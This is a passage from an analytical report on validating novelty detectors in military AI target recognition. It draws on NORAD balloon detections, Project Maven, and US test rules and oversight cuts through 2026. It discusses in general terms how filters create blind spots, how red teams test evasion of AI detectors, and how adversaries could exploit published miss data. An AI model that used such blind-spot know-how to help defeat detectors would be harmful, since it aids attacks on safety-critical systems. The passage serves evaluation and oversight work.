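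NORAD then changed its filters to show more small, slow objects. *Balloon incursions prompt NORAD to look at modernising* (European Security & Defence, 2023) reports that NORAD detected three more objects on 10, 11 and 12 February, over Alaska, northern Canada and Lake Huron, and that US fighters shot them all down. In a briefing transcribed in *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (Erickson, 2023), General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, attributed the extra detections to the new settings and a heightened alert. The increase does not provide a miss rate for the old settings, because the filters and the alert level changed in the same week and nobody knows how many objects were in the sky.

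The new settings also produced detections that were hard to identify and track. Officials could not say what the three objects were, and acknowledged that companies and researchers fly harmless equipment at similar heights. On 11 February, F-15s searched for one contact until dusk without finding it. Radar operators then lost the track, and hours later they picked up a contact farther east that was probably the same object.

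In both 1973 and 2023, the novelty fell in a range that the equipment did not cover or that operators had chosen to ignore. The CIA points out that Arab air defences used so many radio bands that no fighter could carry equipment against all of them, and NORAD's operators could not have examined every slow echo. A novelty detector cannot catch what an earlier filter has discarded. In the radar system described at the start, the search for candidate objects is one such filter. Suppose it discards 60% of the images of a new vehicle and the detector misses 20% of the rest. The whole system then misses 68%, but a tester who feeds chips straight into the detector will measure a miss rate of 20%. Testers should list the speeds, sizes and frequencies that each stage discards, and insert test signals in those ranges.

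### High confidence from a new angle

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at a slant. The testers then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

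The 90% was the program's own confidence, and Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the two figures don't show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was talking about a test.

The testers found the gap because they knew the right answers, while an operator would have had only the confident labels. If 90% was the average confidence, and the program calculated it like the classifier in the first section, the simplest novelty score would have averaged 0.10, so at most one image in five could have scored 0.50 or more. A detector with its threshold at 0.50 would therefore have released wrong labels for at least 55 of every 100 images.

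Simpson blamed the training data. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not show which change hurt performance. Several things often change together in field cases too. In 1973, forces faced new missiles, denser defences and a surprise attack at the same time. A test that adds a new vehicle to otherwise familiar scenes leaves out much of what makes such cases difficult.

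Snow can make even familiar objects harder for a system to identify. Project Maven is a US military system that uses machine learning to find objects in drone and satellite images. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT*, a summary of New York Times reporting from 2024, cites Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time in ordinary conditions and 30% in snow. According to The Wire China, the military first used the technology in deserts, which may partly explain the drop in snow. The 84% and 60% figures come from tests, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

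The snow figure is hard to interpret because it covers only Maven, and soldiers may also find tanks harder to identify in snow. It also combines tanks that Maven overlooked with tanks that it mislabelled. A novelty detector could have helped only with the mislabelled tanks, by withholding the wrong labels, because it could not have flagged a tank that Maven never picked out. If it had flagged every snowy image, it would also have withheld the 30% that Maven got right. Inkawhich found the same trade-off between new conditions and new objects in radar images.

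### A school in the target records

Available accounts of the 2026 campaign against Iran give the number of strikes but no figures on how well classifiers handled unfamiliar inputs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the campaign hit over 3,000 targets in its first days. One strike hit a school, and US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The Decoder attributes the error to ageing databases and a missed note that identified the building as a school.

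That failure was in the records rather than the sensing. An image of the school could have closely resembled the training data, in which case a novelty detector working correctly would not have flagged it. Counting the case as a missed novelty would attribute the error to detectors, which were never meant to catch it.

The pace of the strikes is more relevant. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* observes that the United States had not conducted precision strikes at this rate in its modern history. Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 5%, and analysts can review 200 flags a day. On a day with 2,000 images that contain nothing novel, the detector raises about 100 false alarms, and analysts can review them all. On a day with 40,000, it raises about 2,000, and most flags go unread even though the error rate is the same. An exercise at the slower pace would not reveal this problem.

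### Why these cases cannot give a miss rate

Cases become public mainly when something goes wrong and someone is willing to describe it. OECD's *US Military's Project Maven AI Causes Harm and Faces Limitations in Ukraine* (2024) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards and is based on a single newspaper article. If a detector had correctly flagged a new jammer and an analyst had dealt with it, the database would have had no incident to record.

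Other cases are missing because they are kept secret. A force has strong reason to hide any weakness it finds in its own detectors or the enemy's. Doyle notes that one US team's report on the 1973 war was declassified in 1982, while another team's remains unavailable. Details of surprises in Ukraine or Iran may take as long to appear.

Public reports of failures give little information about how often a detector misses novelties. Suppose two detectors are each exposed to 100 kinds of novelty. One misses five and the other misses 80, but only three of each detector's misses become public. Anyone reading the news would know of three failures for each detector and no successes, so they would have no basis for preferring the one that catches 95%.

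A single confirmed failure is enough to refute a claim that a system handles every case of that kind. It can also supply a new test. Once NORAD knew how to look for balloons, it could check whether its other radars and filters would find them. Like a red team's old decoys, such a test would become a weaker guide to the next surprise as engineers adapted the equipment to pass it.

### Peacetime logs and crisis conditions

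Armed forces also keep records of unexplained detections, which avoid some of the bias towards disasters. VanHerck said that NORAD had for years sent fighters to investigate radar tracks that it could not match to any aircraft. Investigators attributed some of the tracks to birds or weather and found no explanation for others. A log of these tracks would help estimate how many false alarms a detector raises on an ordinary day. It would be much less useful for estimating misses, because it would include only objects that the radar detected and the filters let through. A log of live detections could not have included the four balloons that NORAD did not detect at the time.

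Many entries also lack a reliable label, so the log alone is not enough to judge whether a detector handled them correctly. Suppose a detector flags 40 of 50 unexplained tracks. If all 50 were foreign balloons, it missed 20% of them, but if they were all flocks of birds that the system should have recognised, it raised 40 false alarms.

Even a complete and correctly labelled log would describe only peacetime. The CIA reports that Egypt sent sensitive messages by landline before the 1973 war so that Israel could not intercept them, and had to use radio once the fighting began. Peacetime radio recordings would have contained little of the wartime traffic, just as they would contain no wartime reserve modes. Egypt had also built earth mounds overlooking the Israeli side of the Suez Canal, which observers took for lookout posts. When the war started, tanks and anti-tank missile teams appeared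 on them. A detector trained on peacetime images would have learned to treat the mounds as normal.

The logs can become more useful after a surprise. At the February 2023 briefing, Melissa Dalton, a senior Pentagon official, said studying the recovered objects might help officials re-examine earlier incidents they had overlooked. They can do that only if the original data still exist. If a filter deletes slow echoes before storage, nobody can search them for earlier balloons, so forces should keep at least a sample of what their filters discard.

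## What military test rules ask for

Surprises in the field usually expose a gap only after it has done harm, so armed forces also need rules for testing detectors before they enter service. The main US rules for testing AI systems are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. They come from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. The manual was still in force and unamended as of July 2026, according to *DoW Issuances*, the official list kept by the department, since renamed the Department of War.

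The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as the radar classifiers in earlier sections do. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until procedures for testing them mature.

### A dataset the developers never see

The manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the classifier on one and tune it on another from the same population. They share a third with the testers to check the finished model. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test dataset, to themselves. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both. It must include "new examples (i.e., out-of-distribution samples)" and must not contain any instance that appears in the other three.

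Withholding the data keeps developers from choosing settings with the same outliers they use to report results, a fault that Zhang and colleagues found in published research. Programme managers must also give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, because testers cannot pick unfamiliar vehicles without knowing which ones the network has already seen.

The manual's ban on shared instances still allows the same kind of object to appear in both the training and test data. A developer could train on 100 images of a captured drone while the testers kept another 100 for testing, and both would comply with the manual. To prevent this, testers would have to separate the datasets by kind of object, as with outlier exposure.

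Withheld data, like a red team's old decoys, become less useful as testers reuse them and developers learn what the last version missed. The manual provides for the independent dataset to grow over time, which helps mainly if testers add new kinds of examples and not just more images.

### Novelties that planners have already imagined

The manual requires the independent dataset to use "pre-existing scenarios", such as the defence planning scenarios in which officials describe possible future wars. These are a good choice because they are tied to real missions and their writers had no stake in a particular detector's score. Different programmes can also use the same scenarios, which makes their results easier to compare.

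However, a pre-existing scenario can contain only what its planners had thought of. An emitter that intelligence services know well but that is missing from the classifier's training data can serve as a fair outlier in a test. Planners can only guess at a hidden wartime reserve mode. The manual also tells testers to allow for spurious or erroneous inputs and to plan for conditions that could push a system beyond its expected limits, but someone still has to think of those conditions.

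Another difficulty is that the out-of-distribution samples are meant to demonstrate "robustness to diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". This mostly describes known objects in new conditions. A good classifier keeps giving the right label in those cases, but it has no right label to give an unfamiliar vehicle. A tester could fill the out-of-distribution part of the dataset with T-72s in snow, rain and dust, report high accuracy and comply with the manual without showing the system an unfamiliar vehicle.

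The manual is better on combinations of conditions and on deliberate attacks. The methods it lists for testers include combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between factors. For ten factors with five settings each, a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair of settings, which would be enough to reveal a bad interaction between jamming and rain.

Live-fire evaluation, which examines how well a system survives attack, must include evasion (deceiving the AI) and interrogation (querying it for information). An opponent looking for decoys that get past a detector would do both. But the manual sets no minimum for the red team's time, access or number of tries, so if the red team fails, the result is hard to interpret.

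### No passing score

The manual does not state how testers should choose outliers, how many kinds they need or what detection rate is good enough. Each programme picks its own measures, and the manual gives accuracy, precision and recall as examples. Applied to a novelty detector, precision is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share of novel inputs that the detector flags, or 100% minus the miss rate. Detector A from the first section, with its 5% false alarm rate and 20% miss rate, shows how much the choice matters:

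| Detector and inputs | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, test with 1,000 known chips and 100 novel ones | 94% | 62% | 80% |
| Detector A, service with 9,990 known chips and 10 novel ones | 95% | 1.6% | 80% |
| A detector that never flags anything, same chips in service | 99.9% | undefined | 0% |

The detector that does nothing has the highest accuracy of these. The 1.6% precision in service matches the first section, where one flag in 63 was correct. Recall is the most useful of the three measures, but only when reported with a false alarm rate.

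The manual also suggests judging whether a test is adequate by its diversity, which it defines as how similar the test data are to the training data. Testers could easily misuse this measure by treating dissimilarity as a merit. After outlier exposure, Inkawhich's radar detector was much better at detecting handwritten digits than unfamiliar vehicles, so adding digits would make the test look more thorough and the detector look better.

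The manual sets no passing score, so every programme writes its own requirement, and a weak one would still comply. Leaving out the score is defensible because the manual covers many sorts of system, and a miss that wastes an analyst's time is less serious than one that sends a missile at the wrong target. The manual therefore ties the scope of testing to an assessment of the risks to each mission.

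The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises the government teams that test systems during development, is more open about the limits of testing. It considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small input changes can change the output and because results depend on the training data in complex ways. This makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. The guidebook recommends mathematical proof as a supplement, which for a novelty detector can help with false alarms but is of little use for misses. It also urges test teams to get involved early and help write testable requirements.

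The requirement "The system shall detect novel threats" is too vague to test. A testable version might draw 59 vehicle types at random from a named list, exclude them from the training data, and require the detector to flag at least 90% of the images of each type, at a threshold that flags no more than 5% of known vehicles recorded in the latest exercise. If it passes, the force can be 95% confident that the detector would fail this standard on fewer than 5% of the types on the list. It helps to involve testers early because they have to reserve the types before developers train on every recording they can find.

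### Stand-ins for enemy weapons

Military testers had to work without enemy equipment long before machine learning. They fly target drones in place of enemy aircraft, transmit from replicas of enemy radars and launch target missiles at missile defences. Success against such surrogates can be a poor predictor of performance against the real weapon, as the Patriot's record in 1991 showed.

The main US safeguard is to have intelligence officials approve the model of the threat. For systems that DOT&E oversees, its simulation guidance gives the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether a model properly represents a foreign force or weapon. This takes the decision away from the developers, who would benefit from an easy opponent. However, the officials can compare the model only with what they know about the weapon. This is a strong check for a radar that intelligence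 collectors have recorded many times, but a model may match the intelligence perfectly and still leave out a hidden reserve mode that the officials don't know about.

A surrogate that suited older equipment may also be wrong for a neural network. A replica emitter can test a warning receiver that compares frequency and pulse timing with a stored library if it reproduces those two properties. A network trained on raw signals may also respond to tiny irregularities in the transmitter's hardware. It might flag an American-built replica because of irregularities in the replica's own hardware, then accept the real radar. Similarly, it might flag a simulated image because of how the image was generated, then accept a real image of the same object.

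Before testers can rely on a simulation in an official evaluation, someone has to accredit it, which means approving it for that use. The Department of Defense (2014) advised testers not to accredit a simulation until they had rigorously compared its predictions with live data, "if possible". The current procedures are in the department's *DoDM 5000.102* (2024), which the AI manual tells testers to follow. Testers can't make that comparison for a tank that no radar has imaged. They can still compare the simulated radar, terrain and known vehicles with measurements, but not the simulated tank, which is the part that is supposed to be novel.

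For environments that mix live and simulated elements, the AI manual focuses accreditation on how faithfully they represent the US system and its surroundings. That focus is sensible but incomplete, because a novelty score depends just as much on the simulated target. The manual also doesn't call for simulated known vehicles as a control. It does require test plans to state which data are real and which are synthetic, so a reader could ask for separate results on each. The UK Ministry of Defence expects to add simulation guidance on several subjects, including threat models and AI.

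### The case for faster fielding

Since 2025, the Pentagon has prioritized speed over much of this process. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That means accepting a higher risk of buying a flawed weapon to lower the risk that troops fight without a weapon they need.

This argument has some force for novelty detectors, because enemy equipment keeps changing. Certifying a single system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks, a defence publication that supports much of the deregulation but wants more capacity for testing. Suppose units meet ten new decoys of the same type each month and the current detector misses every one. About ten decoys get through if developers retrain and field the detector within a month, and about 120 if approval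 takes a year.

The update could also make the detector worse at catching other unfamiliar objects. Suppose units meet 300 such objects a month, and retraining raises the miss rate on them from 20% to 25%. That adds 15 misses a month, more than the ten decoys the update catches, and nobody would know without testing the updated detector on other novelties. Assembling a withheld dataset for this test is slow, but running a new version of the detector on it should then take only hours or days. Much of the delay that reformers complain about comes from approvals and paperwork, which a force could shorten without dropping the test.

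The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also argued that better testing can be faster. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO compared Pentagon policies with leading companies' practices. GAO recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and using digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a system. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five.

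According to War on the Rocks, the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are in statute. Federal law requires operational and live-fire testing, but the rule about withheld data and out-of-distribution samples is in a manual, so the board could probably waive it. *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would provide for design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons. The board could not waive such requirements if Congress wrote them into law.

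The strategy also required the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. Most of those are generative models, which the 2024 manual doesn't cover. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects, so there is little public evidence yet that the faster approach works.

### A smaller test office

Critics doubt that enough people remain to do the testing. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), his reasons were that the office had redundant functions not required by law and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The order cut the office's staff of 94 by about half and its 126 authorised civilian posts by about three-quarters.

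The best evidence of the effects is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), summarised in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of the programmes that left the list had finished testing, merged or ended, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes.

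The list matters for novelty detectors because, for programmes on it, DOT&E approves exceptions to the AI manual. Staff also told GAO that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, where reserve modes and unfamiliar jammers are most likely to appear. The reorganisation eliminated a directorate that handled emerging technologies, though the office set up new units for cyber and space.

GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a fielded system that had failed for this reason. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it. War on the Rocks accepts that many of the old barriers should have been removed but argues that waivers cannot make up for a shortage of engineers, data and computing power.

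Outsiders can also see less of the results. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that DOT&E removed its annual reports from public view, including some that had been available for years, despite a legal obligation to publish them. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. For novelty detectors, that worry is partly justified, because an opponent could use a table of the vehicles a detector misses to decide what to build. But publishing how many kinds were tested, how they were chosen and how much access the attackers had would reveal much less, and Congress would need this information to judge whether a test was any good.

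In March 2026, the Pentagon asked companies for an evaluation harness, software that connects to AI models and runs standard tests on them. According to ExecutiveGov, the harness must support adversarial evaluations, and vendors must propose ways to create benchmarks that resist gaming and can change as models do. Government-owned tests would reduce the Pentagon's reliance on vendors' benchmarks. The published summary does not mention unfamiliar inputs, so the harness will help validate novelty detectors only if someone adds such inputs to the benchmarks.

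GAO reported again on 14 October 2026, this time on the department's Responsible AI programme, whose principles call for testing and monitoring AI systems. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete as of April. The programme's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing gap. However, officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts.

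GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. These were ten selected projects out of more than 300, some at an early stage, so the results don't show how common this is across the department. But the 2024 manual requires a monitoring plan, and monitoring matters more for a novelty detector than for most components. Without it, no one would notice if a detector's flag rate jumped from 5% to 30% in the first week of a war.
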